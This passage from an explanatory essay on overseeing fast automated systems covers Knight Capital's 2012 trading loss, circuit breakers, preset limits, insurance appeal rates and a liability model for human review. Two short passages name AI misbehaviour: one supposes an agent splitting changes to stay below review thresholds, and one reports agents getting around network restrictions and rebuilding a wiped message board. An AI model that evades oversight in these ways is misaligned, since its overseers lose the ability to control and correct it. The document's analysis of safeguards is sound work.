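The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

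Knight had installed new code for sending orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The old function was supposed to stop when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted how much had been filled and never retested the rest. When 212 customer orders arrived, the server kept sending new orders for each of them, which led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

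People had several chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building, but their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits and could not block orders. They also had no instructions on when to disconnect, so technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. The technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused the same fault on those servers.

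The damage from a fast system is roughly

harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, disconnecting the system after five minutes would have reduced the loss to about $50 million, so clear authority to stop it would have been valuable. But a person could not have reacted fast enough to keep Knight within its limits. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, and Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, reaching about $6.65 billion. An automatic block could have acted in time, but Knight had not connected the limit to one.

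A person could also have prevented the accident earlier. According to the SEC, a second technician checking the installation could have noticed the missing server. That check would have been slow and simple, and it would have come before anything could go wrong at speed.

The market access rule was already in force. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate, which said that the firm had "processes" to comply but not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a mistake and that he believed he was certifying compliance. The reviews supporting the certificate had not considered whether the system that sent the orders could malfunction. Knight therefore lacked a control it needed, even though it had a legal duty, a named person and a signed document.

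Knight Capital paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case without admitting or denying most of the findings, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. It had already lost about 38 times as much in the accident, but the prospect of a large loss does not make a firm careful about a danger it hasn't noticed.

Prevention looks cheap by comparison. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* reports an SEC estimate that about 500 brokers together spend some $46 million a year complying with the rule, a tenth of what Knight lost that morning. But the estimate may leave out much of the engineering cost, and nobody knows how many accidents the rule prevents.

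### When a trading halt backfires

Exchanges also set limits for the whole market. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% from the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% brings another pause, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The pauses give people time to gather information instead of selling in a panic.

The choice of threshold matters. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how China introduced a stock market circuit breaker with a 5% threshold in January 2016. It halted trading on two of the first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it.

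Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a trading halt can help cause the fall it is supposed to interrupt. As prices approach the threshold for a halt, some investors sell quickly because they fear being unable to sell later, which pushes prices down further. American data from 2013 to 2020 fit the prediction that prices swing more as a halt gets closer, but researchers disagree about whether this explains what happened in China.

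People may respond to limits on AI review in a similar way. If a change that touches 100 files needs a person's approval, as it does at Vercel, a hurried developer can split it into two changes of 50 files each. An agent rewarded for quick merges could learn to do the same. The shop should look for changes that fall just below its limits.

A halt also needs a trigger that measures the right thing. The American market-wide halt operated only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, in 1997, so it did not stop Knight's orders in 2012, when Knight needed a limit on its own trading.

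### What a preset limit can catch

A preset limit works well if a computer can count the harm as it happens and stopping does little damage. The shop could block any second charge for the same order until the customer confirms it. The engineer and the AI reviewers all missed the one-day limit on payment labels, but this block would still have prevented the double charges because it doesn't require anyone to understand the fault. The shop would need its own list of paid orders, since a block that relied on the bank's labels would have failed when they expired. The block would also delay some legitimate charges, such as the second payment on an order paid in two parts.

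The shop could similarly limit how many customer records an agent may delete in an hour. The agents must not be able to change these limits. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that agents in the OpenAI incident got around network restrictions. After staff wiped a message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

The warehouse packer's dismissal is different because nobody can state in advance the number at which a dismissal becomes unfair. The company could pause its system if recommended dismissals suddenly tripled. That would catch a malfunction like Knight's, but it would miss a system that has wrongly picked out two people a week since it was installed, because its error rate would look normal. However, a dismissal can wait a day while a person looks at the evidence.

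The hardest cases are both fast and difficult to define, as in war. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that letting a system act faster than people can respond gives away control. They would treat this as an irreversible decision, which two people must approve in advance or nobody should make. This rule is sensible for weapons but too strict for software that blocks cyberattacks, because switching that software off can do more harm than an occasional mistake.

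### How few people appeal

A limit on the whole system doesn't help someone who has received a single wrong decision. She can appeal to a person outside the chain, and some newer laws on automated decisions give her that right, but appeals correct only the errors that someone contests.

Patients in the United States rarely appeal when a health insurer denies a claim. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, covers plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF found that insurers denied about 85 million claims from in-network providers in 2024, and that patients appealed about 263,000 of these denials, or 0.3%. Insurers upheld their decision in 66% of appeals, so appeals reversed roughly one denial in 1,000.

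Nobody knows how many of the 85 million denials were wrong. If every successful appeal corrected a real error, appeals fixed about a tenth of the errors assuming 1% of denials were wrong, or about 2% of the errors assuming 5% were. Some decisions not to appeal were reasonable, since a quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. The figures also don't separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't.

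Nearly all these appeals went back to the insurer, which is part of the chain. Patients took at least 5,881 cases to an independent reviewer. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a right to independent review.

People appeal more often when an insurer refuses to approve treatment in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans within Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of 4.1 million denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all denials. If one in ten of the unappealed denials was also wrong, nearly as many errors went uncorrected as were corrected through appeals.

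The high success rate does not mean that most denials are wrong. People probably appeal their strongest cases, and some appeals succeed because the doctor adds a missing document.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, for 2025. Among the largest insurers, 67% of appeals succeeded in Medicare Advantage, 43% in HealthCare.gov plans, and 47% in private plans within Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. These figures exclude smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the fall from 80.7% may not be real.

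If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Government inspectors have suggested that this makes insurers look more carefully at appeals, which could help explain the higher success rate. The warehouse could likewise send every contested dismissal to an outside reviewer without making the worker apply again. It could also send the reviewer a random sample of uncontested dismissals to estimate how many workers who never appealed would have won.

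### A promise that costs money to break

Appeals leave most of the work to the person harmed by the error, while liability can put the cost on the organisation that promised a proper review. Bauer models how large that liability must be.

Suppose the shop pays an outside firm $100,000 to check its code. The firm uses AI but promises that skilled engineers will step in when the AI fails. The shop can't tell whether the engineers are any good. The firm can make its promise believable by agreeing to pay a fixed sum if the work fails and the shop can prove it. A firm with good engineers will fix most of the AI's failures and rarely have to pay, while a firm that only pretends to have them will pay often.

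The payment, L, has to compensate the shop on average. If the contract is worth v and the shop can prove a failure with probability θ, then L must be at least v/θ. With θ at 80%, that is $125,000. But L can't exceed what the firm can pay or what a court will enforce. If the lower of these two limits is M times v, the promise works only if θ is at least 1/M.

The AI systems themselves affect θ. If the system that checks the work is built on the same model as the one that produced it, it will miss some of the same errors, and the shop will find it harder to prove a failure. Bauer writes this as θ = θ₀(1 − ξκ). Here θ₀ is the chance of proving a failure when the two systems share nothing, ξ is how heavily they rely on the same model, and κ is the share of AI errors that are common to both. The main condition is then

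ξκ ≤ 1 − 1/(Mθ₀)

For the promise to keep working as AI improves, this must hold at the level that κ eventually approaches.

With M at 2 and θ₀ at 80%, the firm's promise is believable only if ξκ is no higher than 0.375. If ξκ is 0.5, the chance of proving a failure drops to 40% and the necessary payment rises to $250,000, which is above the $200,000 ceiling. The choice of AI reviewer therefore affects the shop's legal protection as well as how many faults get caught.

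If courts enforce only the actual loss, M is at most 1 and the condition fails even when the systems share nothing. The shop would recover $100,000 for the failures it could prove and nothing for the rest. Since a 2015 Supreme Court judgment, English law has allowed a larger agreed payment if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human fallback as such an interest.

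In the model, courts will see an interest worth protecting only if clients can tell real human fallback from a pretence, and clients can tell only if courts enforce the larger payments. As a result, if insurers stopped covering AI failures for long enough, courts could revert to enforcing payment only for the actual loss, and might continue to do so after the insurance returned.

Since Bauer calibrated the parameters instead of estimating them, the model shows how the argument works but can't predict what courts will do. Bauer also founded and runs a compliance firm, which could benefit if companies worry about proving their oversight.

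Liability works best when an organisation knows about a danger but could leave someone else to pay for it. Knight bore its own loss and still missed the fault. The contract should also make the firm pay rather than its engineers, or it will create another moral crumple zone.

### Speed, cost and failure

| Arrangement | How fast it acts | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person and public record | Before the decision if a challenge changes it, otherwise afterwards | The organisation and the person named | Nobody imposes consequences |
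| Supervisor with stop authority | As fast as a person can notice and decide | The organisations that fund it and wait for its decisions | The supervisor depends on the organisation or never uses the power |
| Preset limit or halt | Almost immediately | The organisation, and anyone whose legitimate work it blocks | It measures the wrong thing, people work around it, or nobody connects it |
| Appeal to an outsider | After the decision | Mostly the person who appeals | Few people appeal |
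| Liability | After the harm | The organisation or its insurer | The victim can't prove the failure, or the organisation can't pay |

An organisation that combines these arrangements still has to decide who may restart a system after a stop. Stock trading resumes automatically after 15 minutes because the pause is meant to give people time to think. At Knight, the faulty code would still have been on the server after that pause. An AI system that has hit a limit should therefore stay off until a named person has found and recorded the cause. That person should not be the manager whose targets suffer while the system is down.
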